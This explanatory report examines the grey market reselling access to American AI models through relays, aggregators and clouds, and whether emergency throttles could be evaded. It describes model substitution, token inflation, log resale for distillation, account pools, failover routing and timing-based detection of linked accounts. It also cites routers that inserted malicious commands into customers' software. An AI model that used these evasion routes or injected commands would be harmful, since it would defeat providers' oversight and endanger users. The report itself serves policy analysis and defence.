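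In the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on questions from the US medical licensing exam through the official API, but about 37 percent through the three services. All three services still passed the identity test for that model. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model but reduced or disabled its reasoning to save money.

Wu and colleagues more recently tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that the official models answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence for a link is weak. *Real Money,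 Fake Models* found no link between price and accuracy, but it covered only three services.

A relay can also avoid detection by substituting another model's answers for only some of its own. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and their test flagged the mixture only 4 percent of the time. When the team retested the relays 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. The sample included only relays with an English interface that accepted cards or PayPal, so relays aimed at Chinese customers may behave differently.

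For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, and it charged for the extra tokens. Such a surplus can cancel much of an advertised discount. A customer who sends 1,000 tokens at a tenth of the official price, but is billed for 5,200, pays 52 percent of what the official API would charge. The researchers could not tell whether the relays had inflated the count or added their own instructions to each request.

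If a relay advertises a throttled model but answers with another, its sales do not add to use of the throttled model, so counting them as leakage would overstate it. A throttle would also give relays more reason to substitute models, because genuine access would cost more and customers would still struggle to tell the difference. Overall AI use could still recover if the substitute came from a provider that had not imposed a throttle.

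### Selling customers' logs

The relay's operator can keep a copy of every prompt and answer, because they pass through the relay in readable form. Logs from coding agents are especially valuable because they can contain a firm's code, the model's successive attempts at a problem and signs of which answer worked. An AI developer could use these logs for *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

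Several Chinese developers have said that the relays' real profit comes from these logs, and that cheap access mainly serves to attract customers. Qian reports this claim but says it is unverified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, and who buys them. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning outputs with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They could equally have come from relays or from someone's own account. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who describes distillation as an industry worth billions of yuan, but this is hearsay.

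Testing a relay from outside cannot show whether it stores conversations, because a relay that stores them can return the same answers as one that deletes them. Researchers have better evidence of other abuses. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, intermediaries that forward requests to providers much as relays do. Eighteen of them misused credentials passing through them, and nine inserted malicious commands for customers' software to run. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses from the relays they tested, but they sent simple, isolated requests that might not have triggered an attack.

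If log sales subsidise the relays, they could weaken a throttle, because operators could afford to keep buying accounts after prices rose above what customers' fees would cover.

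## How large the resale market is and whom it serves

Much of the demand for relays comes from *regional restrictions*, a provider's refusal to serve users or owners from certain countries. Developers there cannot open accounts directly at any price. Relays' low prices attract other customers, including some who could buy from the provider. The size of this trade matters for a throttle because relay customers already have a way around the limits, and relay operators already have suppliers who can provide more accounts.

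### Countries and owners the providers refuse

Anthropic publishes a list of the countries where it offers Claude and refuses users everywhere else. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), names eleven countries missing from the list: Russia, China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ named four of them (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran) in its September 2025 coverage of Anthropic's rules. According to *Real Money, Fake Models*, customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly either, and OpenAI warns that anyone who uses or resells it from an unsupported country may lose their account.

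These exclusions are mainly company policy. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes the ban on Chinese users as the companies' own, and Anthropic's stock-market prospectus describes a government restriction on serving customers linked to China as a future possibility. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, instead attributes the ban to the US government.

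China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but Qian reports that most relays skip this without punishment and that the government has little interest in stopping developers from using American models. In June 2026, China's security ministry warned that relays could steal accounts and spy on developers' devices, and advised developers to use authorised platforms, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026).

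Until September 2025, a Chinese company could buy access to Claude through a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route by excluding organisations whose owners control them from an unsupported region, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

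Suppose a Dutch holding company owns all of a software firm in Singapore, and a Beijing company owns 60 percent of the holding company. Anthropic would refuse the Singapore firm, although neither the firm nor its immediate owner is in China. If the Beijing company owned 40 percent, the firm would fall below the 50 percent ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the ownership structure gave the Beijing company control. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies subject to that law could use Claude to develop competing models through distillation.

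The Claude ban that several Russian outlets reported as new in November 2026 dated from the previous year, and its country list was identical to the one from May, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) had reported that Anthropic would block organisations under Russian control from November 12, including those that reach Claude through cloud platforms. Anthropic had presented its announcement as a clarification.

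Meduza describes three groups that the rules exclude: people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. To apply the rules, a provider has to know where a user is, who employs them and who owns the employer. An internet address gives some evidence of location but not of the employer or its owners, so an employee of a Moscow firm who works in Berlin may look like any other German customer. If the user connects through a relay, the provider can't see their location either.

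From November 20, 2026, OpenAI also tightens control by screening outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

### Who buys

Qian found that relay customers in China include professors, students, technology workers, independent developers and hobbyists. Some firms route their internal work through relays, and others build relay access into their own products. These profiles come from informal conversations, so they show the variety of customers but not how much each group uses relays.

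These customers can use Chinese models, but many prefer American ones for programming. In June 2026, The Star reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top six places in a coding index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The highest-ranked Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max.

Price also draws customers in supported countries, who don't need a way around regional restrictions. Half of the English-language relays that Wu and colleagues tested charged less than the official price, so lifting the restrictions would not remove these customers' reason to use a relay.

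Academics' use of relays is easier to document because many researchers publish their code. *Real Money, Fake Models* started with 2,113 papers that had public code, all from two AI conferences in 2024, and found 92 projects that called a model through an API, 21 of them through an unofficial seller. It then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same sellers' addresses and repeated the search until it found no new sellers. By December 2025 it had identified 187 papers that used unofficial sellers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Most of the researchers who wrote them worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

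The count of 187 is a minimum, since the search could not find researchers who kept their code private or left the seller's address out of it. The figure of 21 of 92 can't represent academic research in general, because the sample came from two conferences on AI and language processing. Neither number measures how many tokens the researchers bought.

AI laboratories are the buyers that most concern the US government. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum describing "industrial-scale" campaigns, mostly by groups in China, to distil American models. Anthropic has linked fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*.

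Qian argues that official descriptions of the market wrongly treat relays as something a few laboratories set up for distillation, when a much larger public uses them for ordinary work. The two views are compatible, because a few laboratories could buy a large share of the tokens and still be a tiny share of the customers. A laboratory could also run its own account pool, or buy logs from relays instead of access. No one has published a breakdown of relay traffic by type of customer that would settle the question.

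Evidence about Russian buyers is thinner. One buyer was the student mentioned earlier, whom Sysdig found using stolen credentials. Belyi (2026) reports in *Код вне доступа*, an article in the newspaper Izvestia, that Russians overpay for Claude accounts that aren't guaranteed to work, and that fraudsters have begun to sell fake ones.

Payments give another indirect view of demand. Chainalysis surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. That fits customers rushing to try the models, but Chainalysis acknowledges that it can't confirm the cause from its data. The method misses customers who pay through WeChat or Alipay, and it can show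 when demand changes but not how large the market is. Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells this kind of payment tracing.

A provider's own statistics by country can mislead because they record where a request enters its network. In April 2026, Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world, and Qian suggests that some of that use came from China. Singapore also has a large technology industry, and the ranking does not separate local use from Chinese use.

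### What customers pay

Qian reports that relays usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that would cost $1 at official prices, which is an 86 percent discount at about seven yuan to the dollar. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent. Of the 49 relays Lenhard tracked, the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94.1 to 97.8 percent off the official list price.

The largest discount is therefore not typical. A customer who gets it pays 2.2 percent of the official price, less than a quarter of what a customer with a 90 percent discount pays.

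One package on a price-comparison site offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or 0.13 yuan (about 2 cents) for each dollar of usage. Lenhard gets the units wrong and gives the rate as 13 cents of usage for every dollar spent, which would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic.

All of these are advertised prices, and the real discount can be much smaller if a relay inflates its token counts or answers with a cheaper model. Even so, a regional restriction has not made American models scarce and expensive in China, at least for customers who accept the risk of being cheated or having their work copied. The high prices in Russia don't contradict this, because Belyi describes sales of whole accounts rather than of tokens through a relay.

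### How many relays there are

The largest count comes from Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data and later raised the total to more than 80,000. The relays sat on 457 different networks. No hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so if any one company removed every relay on its network, at least about 89 percent would keep running.

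The researchers kept searching after the first eight days, so the rise to 80,000 does not mean that the market grew more than sevenfold. They also counted servers rather than businesses, and one operator can run many servers. Some servers may belong to people who share access with a few friends. Qian notes that some Chinese developers build private relays to keep their code away from commercial operators.

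Team Cymru's scan may also have missed part of the market. Of the first 10,867 relays, 10,809 ran one of two related programs by the same developer. Lenhard found a different pair of gateways behind almost every relay, and *Real Money, Fake Models* also found that pair to be the most common. The studies may have looked at different links in the supply chain. The newer of the two programs in Team Cymru's count can turn subscriptions into API access, as pool operators do, while Lenhard and *Real Money, Fake Models* started from services that sell to the public. If the studies did look at different links, a single purchase could pass through both kinds of server.

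Much of the activity behind the servers is commercial. Markovic reports that the newer program's public page listed 26 business sponsors. Of these, 15 sold access to models through relays, seven sold connections through household internet addresses, and two sold accounts. Feldman reports that about six tenants of one Beijing office building make their living by reselling American models. Lenhard found price-comparison sites and programs that pay people to refer new customers. These findings suggest that the trade is established, but they don't show its volume.

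### From bytes to tokens

Team Cymru also measured the traffic of one cluster of 304 relays on rented servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August 2026, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent about 14 terabytes of data to the cluster and received more than 7 terabytes back. The researchers could see which addresses exchanged data and how much, but could not read the prompts or answers.

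English text takes up about four bytes per token, one for each character. If the 14 terabytes had been nothing but uncompressed English text, the customers would have sent:

14,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token = 3.5 trillion tokens

That is about 440 billion tokens a day, or 110 million for each of the 4,000 addresses. A whole office can share one address, and a single coding agent can also send a great deal of text. Once the agent's conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, it sends about 400 kilobytes at every step, so 1,100 steps would account for an average address's daily traffic.

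For several reasons, 3.5 trillion is best treated as a ceiling:

- Images take up far more bytes than text for the same number of tokens. A one-megabyte image would count as 250,000 tokens in this calculation, but a provider typically counts an image as a few thousand at most.
- Encryption, addresses and formatting add bytes to every request without adding text for the model to read.
- Some requests fail, and the customer's software sends them again.
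- A relay may answer with a substituted model, in which case the tokens never reach the provider whose model the customer paid for.

The estimate of 3.5 trillion tokens includes a lot of repeated text, because coding agents usually resend the entire conversation at each step. If a conversation grows by 1,000 tokens a step, it contains 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the agent has sent 5.05 million. Providers count the repeated tokens, so they belong in the total. But customers wrote far less new text than the total suggests, and servers can process much of the repeated text with little computation if they have stored it.

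The ceiling is also approximate. Program code and Chinese text can contain fewer than four bytes per token, and if the traffic was compressed, the original text was larger than the traffic measured. These effects would raise the estimate, but probably by less than images and other non-text data would lower it.

The download volume suggests that the cluster carried much besides ordinary requests. Markovic also reports that 17 relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. At that ratio, the cluster's customers would have downloaded about 240 gigabytes, but they downloaded more than 7 terabytes. Images or unrelated traffic could explain the gap, and so could differences in how the relays and Anthropic format and compress their answers.

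The 81 gigabytes are the closest thing to a direct measurement of resold Claude use. At four bytes a token, that is at most about 20 billion tokens. The traffic could be automated querying for distillation, but coding agents that resend long conversations and receive short answers would produce a similar ratio of data sent to data received. Data from the 17 relays also doesn't measure the total resold traffic reaching Anthropic, because other relays may send requests through further servers or through a cloud company that sells Claude.

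### Resale as a share of total use

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough sense of scale. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $1.46 billion every eight days. If all 3.5 trillion tokens had gone to Anthropic at an illustrative average official price of $5 per million, they would have been worth $17.5 million, or 1.2 percent of eight days' revenue. At $1 per million, which may be closer for text that is mostly repeated, the share would be 0.24 percent. The 20 billion tokens that went straight to Anthropic would be worth about $100,000 at $5 per million.

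The cluster was very likely unusually busy, so its traffic is a poor basis for estimating the total across all 80,000 relays. The researchers did not choose it at random, and many of the other relays may have few customers or none. Multiplying its traffic by 263 to cover every relay would give 920 trillion tokens in eight days. At $5 per million, these would be worth $4.6 billion, more than three times Anthropic's entire revenue for the period. Even at $1, they would equal 63 percent of it. Such a total isn't strictly impossible, because some of the requests would go to other providers, and stolen or free accounts bring in no revenue.

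Claims from inside the trade are also a poor basis for estimating the market's size. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who boasted of 20 terabytes of traffic on the first day online. That is about as much as all 304 relays in the cluster exchanged with their Chinese and Hong Kong customers in eight days.

None of these figures shows what share of a provider's use or revenue comes from resale. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) discloses that third parties have gotten around the company's controls and that its compliance measures have not always worked. Zhou's list of the main disclosures about China gives no figure for the resulting use.

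The providers are best placed to make an estimate. Markovic reports that Team Cymru has given the affected companies the addresses of the relays it found. A provider could search its records for those addresses and add up the tokens charged to the accounts behind them. The result would be a minimum, because the provider would miss relays that hide their addresses by sending requests through household connections or another operator's pool.

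## Spreading requests over several providers, clouds and models

A customer who reaches a limit can often get more of the same model without using a relay or opening a second account with the same provider. Developers sell their models through several companies, each with its own accounts, and competing models can do much of the same work. Ordinary business software sends requests to another seller when it reaches a limit. An emergency throttle that covered only some sellers or models would let usage continue through the others, even if nobody broke a rule.

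### Who sells a model and who knows the customer

A developer may sell a model through cloud companies, aggregators and applications that other firms build on it, as well as through its own API. Outside the developer's own API, another company does some or all of the work of issuing accounts, setting limits and receiving requests.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude in two ways. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model, bills the customer and sets the quotas, and AWS says it does not share customers' data with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the other service, in which Anthropic runs the model, sets the limits and processes the prompts, while AWS handles logins and billing. In an emergency, Anthropic could lower the limits on this second service itself, but it would need AWS to lower those on Bedrock.

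A company that signs up for Claude Platform on AWS gets a new Anthropic organization, separate from any it already has. That organization starts on the same schedule of limits as a direct customer, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. The service also has its own pool of computing capacity. Anthropic tells customers they can run work on more than one platform and switch when one fails.

A company can therefore legitimately hold three allowances for Claude. Suppose each allows 100 units a day and the company uses 100 in total. If Anthropic and AWS halve all three limits, the company can still use 150 units, so the cut doesn't affect it. To halve the company's use, they would have to add up its use across the three services and cap the total at 50 units, or cut each limit to a sixth of its original level.

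Bedrock customers need an AWS account and a valid payment method. Anthropic also requires most first-time users of its models there to submit a form giving their company's name, website, industry and intended use, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. An individual without a company website can link to a personal project instead. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, so nobody reviews the answers first. One submission can cover every account in a company's AWS organization.

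The aggregator OpenRouter keeps its own customer accounts. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash, which is a code computed from an identifier without revealing it, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*. The provider can tell these users apart but can't match them to accounts they hold with it directly. If a firm builds an app on OpenRouter and doesn't supply an identifier for each user, all the app's users share one identity, so a block triggered by one of them can affect the whole app.

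OpenRouter does not store prompts or answers unless the customer opts in or the content is flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The provider receives the text without the customer's name, while OpenRouter has the customer's record but usually does not keep the text.

Applications can hide even more about their users from the developer. DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search company, removes IP addresses and other personal details before it forwards prompts from its chatbot. The prompts then appear to the provider to come from DuckDuckGo, according to the company's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?*. Someone who uses the same model in five such apps has five allowances, but the developer sees only five business customers. Some apps also let users connect their own API key. In the productivity app Raycast, only the key's limits then apply, not the app's own AI limits, according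 to Raycast's *Bring Your Own Key*.

### How automatic switching works

Suppose a customer asks OpenRouter for Claude Opus 5. OpenRouter lists the model as available from Google, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, so it has to pick one to try first.

OpenRouter tries providers that have had no significant outage in the past 30 seconds before it tries the rest. It chooses among these stable providers at random, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. In OpenRouter's example, provider A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has just had outages. A's weight is 1 and C's is 1/9, so A gets the first attempt about 90 percent of the time. If A fails, OpenRouter tries C and then B.

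OpenRouter by default sends a request to the next provider of the same model if one is down or returns error 429, which means an account has exceeded its limit. If every provider fails, OpenRouter can try other models, but only if the customer has listed them. It goes through the list once and returns the last error if nothing works. Customers generally pay only for the attempt that succeeds, although some have reported charges for failed ones.

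An emergency throttle that lowered per-account limits would produce the same 429 errors as ordinary heavy use, so the software would respond the same way. Customers might not notice the change unless they checked which provider or model had answered.

Companies can run similar software themselves. LiteLLM's *Router* describes a gateway that spreads requests over several providers, retries failed requests and temporarily stops using any provider that keeps returning errors. Some agents can switch providers without separate software. According to Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, its agent software switches to a backup when it reaches the main provider's rate limit. If the provider states when the limit will reset, the software waits until then to switch back. Otherwise it tries again after a minute and gradually lengthens the interval to four hours.

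### The customer's keys and the aggregator's account

Customers can pay OpenRouter for access, in which case OpenRouter manages the rate limits with each provider. They can also connect keys from their own accounts with providers. The provider's limits for that customer then apply, and the provider can see which account the request belongs to.

A single request can use both the customer's own keys and OpenRouter's capacity. OpenRouter's *BYOK* ("bring your own key") gives the example of a customer with keys for Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic. OpenRouter tries those three keys first, then its own capacity at the same three companies, for up to six attempts to reach a model. The fallback to OpenRouter's capacity is on by default, but customers can turn it off. They can also connect several keys for one provider, although keys from the same organization normally share that organization's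 limit.

If a provider lowered the limits on its customers' own accounts, some of those customers' requests would therefore move automatically to OpenRouter's account. The provider could also lower OpenRouter's limit, but that would affect everyone who shares it, and OpenRouter would have to decide whom to serve. A hospital that bought its access through OpenRouter would keep an exemption only if OpenRouter knew about it and applied it.

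Unlike any single provider, the aggregator can count a customer's use across all of the providers. It could also throttle the traffic it carries. A database failure in August 2025 had a similar effect, stopping its routing for about 50 minutes.

OpenRouter carried 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, about 29 times the 7.18 trillion it carried in a similar week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. That is 30 trillion tokens a day, while the cluster of 304 relays that Team Cymru measured received at most about 440 billion a day from its customers. The comparison covers only one cluster, but it suggests that the open routes carry far more traffic than the hidden ones.

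OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to the whole market because they leave out the developers' own APIs, the cloud platforms and consumer apps, where many customers buy American models.

### How Chinese AI companies reached American models

Automatic switching also helps users whom the providers are trying to keep out. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described such a case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 8, 2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 to train their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

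According to the agencies, the companies used the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, relays, and aggregators that obscured details about the user. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. Johnson (2026) reports in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that the companies spread requests over different accounts, models and platforms. CyberInsider adds that they allegedly sent requests through central routing systems and used pools of accounts.

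OpenRouter sells the same technique for reliability, but uses it to route requests around outages rather than blocked accounts. A provider that closes one route may see the traffic disappear even though it has continued through another. This is why the agencies want model developers, clouds and aggregators to compare their records.

The advisory gives much less detail about quantity. It doesn't divide the billions of tokens among the routes, so it doesn't show whether clouds or relays mattered more. The total also seems small compared with ordinary use, since even 100 billion tokens would be about five minutes of OpenRouter's traffic in November. Some of the dates are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025.

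None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American firms had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry defended distillation but did not discuss how the companies had gained access.

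### If one provider acts alone

If only one provider throttles its models, customers can move their work to its competitors. How much they move depends on how capable the competitors' models are and how much spare computing capacity the competitors have.

Suppose the throttle removes 5,000 units of use a day and other models could do 80 percent of that work well enough. If competitors can serve an extra 3,000 units, leakage can't exceed 60 percent. If they can serve an extra 10,000, leakage could reach 80 percent, limited only by what the other models can do. In general, if the throttle removes C units, other models can do a fraction f of that work, and competitors have S units to spare, leakage can't exceed the smaller of f and S/C.

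Spare capacity is hard to observe from outside. Total use on OpenRouter rose 8.2 percent in the week to November 22, when there was no emergency, so the companies behind it processed about 16 trillion additional tokens. More than half of the increase went to one model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017. Capacity for some models can therefore expand quickly, but this is weak evidence about the most powerful models, whose developers ration them even in normal times.

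Switching can also use up capacity faster than the number of requests suggests, because customers can no longer reuse stored text. The same happens when a relay changes accounts. A provider's new customers may start with low limits, so customers who already have accounts there, or who buy through an aggregator, can move the most work.

Whether switching providers defeats the throttle depends on the emergency. If one model has a dangerous ability that the others lack, moving its users to other models does what the provider intended, even if total AI use hardly falls. If the problem is the number of agents acting faster than people can supervise them, a competitor's agents may be just as harmful. The effect is harder to judge when the models are similar, as Anthropic argued they were when it contested the June order.

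### If the large providers act together

A joint throttle would remove the easiest alternatives if it included the cloud platforms that sell the same models. OpenRouter would still try each provider on the customer's list, but more of those attempts would fail.

Customers can get around per-account limits by spreading requests over several providers, just as they can by opening several accounts with one provider. Suppose a customer uses 100 units a day and has accounts with four providers, each with a daily limit of 100. To halve this customer's use, all four providers would have to cut their limits to an eighth, or 12.5 units. A customer who uses 100 units a day through a single account would then lose seven-eighths of their use. Capping total use at all four providers would avoid this problem.

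Users could still move work to companies outside an agreement among a few large ones, since OpenRouter lists more than 80 providers and 500 models. In the November week, six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter carried, while the three American models among its nine most-used accounted for 19 trillion. A throttle that covered only American models would have left more than half of that traffic unaffected.

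Getting Chinese developers to join would require cooperation between governments that were exchanging accusations in September. But Xinhua reports that the two countries' leaders have agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which could be a place to discuss it. If Chinese developers don't join, the amount of work users could shift to them again depends on how much extra work their servers could take and whether their models could do it.

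### If users turn to open-weight models

An open-weight model can keep running even if its developer joins a throttle, because other people already have copies. Many users still reach such models through a hosting company, which issues accounts and can limit each account's usage. Others rent servers from a cloud company, which knows who is renting but doesn't set a token limit. Users who run a model on their own hardware don't need an account.

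Available chips then set the ceiling. If a server can process 20,000 tokens a second, an invented figure, it can handle about 1.7 billion a day:

20,000 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds = 1.728 billion tokens

Serving OpenRouter's 30 trillion tokens a day would take more than 17,000 such servers running continuously. A server's actual speed depends heavily on the model, the chips and how much of the text is already stored. Buying and installing new servers takes time, so in an emergency lasting days or weeks users would mostly depend on hardware they already own or can rent at once.

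Much of that hardware is already busy with other work. But a throttle would leave some chips idle, because the restricted providers would be serving fewer requests. Cloud companies could rent those chips to people running open-weight models, which would help undo the throttle. Existing contracts might prevent this, and a government could extend the emergency measure to rented chips, but people could still use hardware they own.

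The remaining limit is model capability. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and evidence from 2026 suggests that their models still trail the best American ones on difficult work. In June, American models held the top six places in the coding index that The Star reported. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said Chinese companies were trying to close a performance gap through distillation. The agencies were making a case against those companies, but the coding index is consistent with their claim of a gap.

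Customers' choices show that the gap doesn't matter for every task. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handled 65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the November week, and ABC News reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been gaining users in the United States, where some see Chinese models as cheaper and more efficient. But Yicai Global found that rivals from outside China remained highly competitive for the tasks customers pay most for. Token counts don't measure how far behind the Chinese models are, since low prices also attract use. They suggest that much routine work could move to open-weight models if the chips were available, while customers with the hardest tasks would have more reason to wait for the throttle to end.

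## How providers find linked accounts and how fast they are replaced

A per-account limit works only if the provider can identify accounts with the same owner and close them faster than the owner can open more.

### Signs of a common owner

Someone who runs hundreds of accounts has to pay for them, log in to them and send work through them, and each leaves a record with the provider. The accounts may share a payment card or an internet address. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Its operator logged in through internet addresses that a banned account farm had also used. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

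Providers can also link accounts by comparing their prompts. A request to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary from one account, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that the accounts are coordinated.

Another sign is how much an account is used. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to compare what each subscriber pays with what the subscriber uses, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum and for accounts with the throughput of a large enterprise. In the earlier example of a shared plan, ten people got $1,500 worth of use from a $200 subscription, or 7.5 times what they paid. Immediate maximum use is suspicious because most new users start slowly, while an operator who expects to lose an account soon has reason to use it heavily right away.

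Each of these signs also has innocent explanations. Colleagues share an office network and a company card, and one programmer running several agents can use as much of a plan's allowance as ten light users. An emergency would make the usage signs less reliable. If one provider throttled its models, honest firms would open accounts with its competitors and move their full workload there on the first day, so their accounts would look like newly farmed ones.

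### Linking accounts by timing

Most deployed defences examine one account at a time, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) instead tests all the traffic in a given period, which can reveal a campaign even when its requests are mixed with ordinary ones from other users.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, links accounts without reading any prompts, using only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. Suppose eight programs share 40 keys. Each program sends a request, waits for the answer, and sends its next request on another key. If the programs never pause, exactly eight keys are busy at any moment. Forty unrelated users who were each busy a fifth of the time would also average eight, but the number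 would drift, usually between about five and eleven. Khilar expresses the difference as a ratio:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each key

For the 40 unrelated users, each key has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The 40 variances add up to 6.4, which is also the variance of the total, so R is 1. For the eight programs, the total never changes, so R is 0. A real pool that takes turns this way has an R between 0 and 1.

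Khilar's method works best when another alarm has already identified part of a pool. Given a fifth of a pool's accounts, it ranked the other accounts by how likely they were to belong to the same pool. After 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen outsider at least 92 percent of the time for four kinds of pool. In records from the AI hosting service Chutes, the method also found two real relays, with 46 and 56 accounts. But a search that started with no known accounts failed to find the test pools Khilar had planted in those records.

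A test of prompt content could supply the starting accounts. In earlier work that Khilar cites, such a test identified 12 to 31 percent of a campaign's accounts, and at least 94 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. At those rates, it would identify 2,400 to 6,200 accounts in a pool of 20,000.

These tests ranked at most 3,069 accounts at a time, but a large provider has millions. At that scale, even a small share of the accounts outside the pool could outnumber the pool near the top of the ranking. Timing also can't distinguish a fraudulent pool from a legitimate one. Khilar included a company that spread its work over ten of its own keys, and its traffic looked just like a campaign's.

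### Anthropic's February 2026 report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding agents and the use of software tools. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. It used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. DeepSeek had about 150,000, in which it asked Claude to write out its reasoning, grade answers and produce versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical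 patterns.

Anthropic identified who ran the campaigns from IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It used the metadata to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched other metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its product plans.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It could do this because an account usually works with several models. If a provider throttled only one model, a pool of accounts could move to the provider's other models just as quickly, without anyone opening new ones.

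The laboratories bought access from relays that spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

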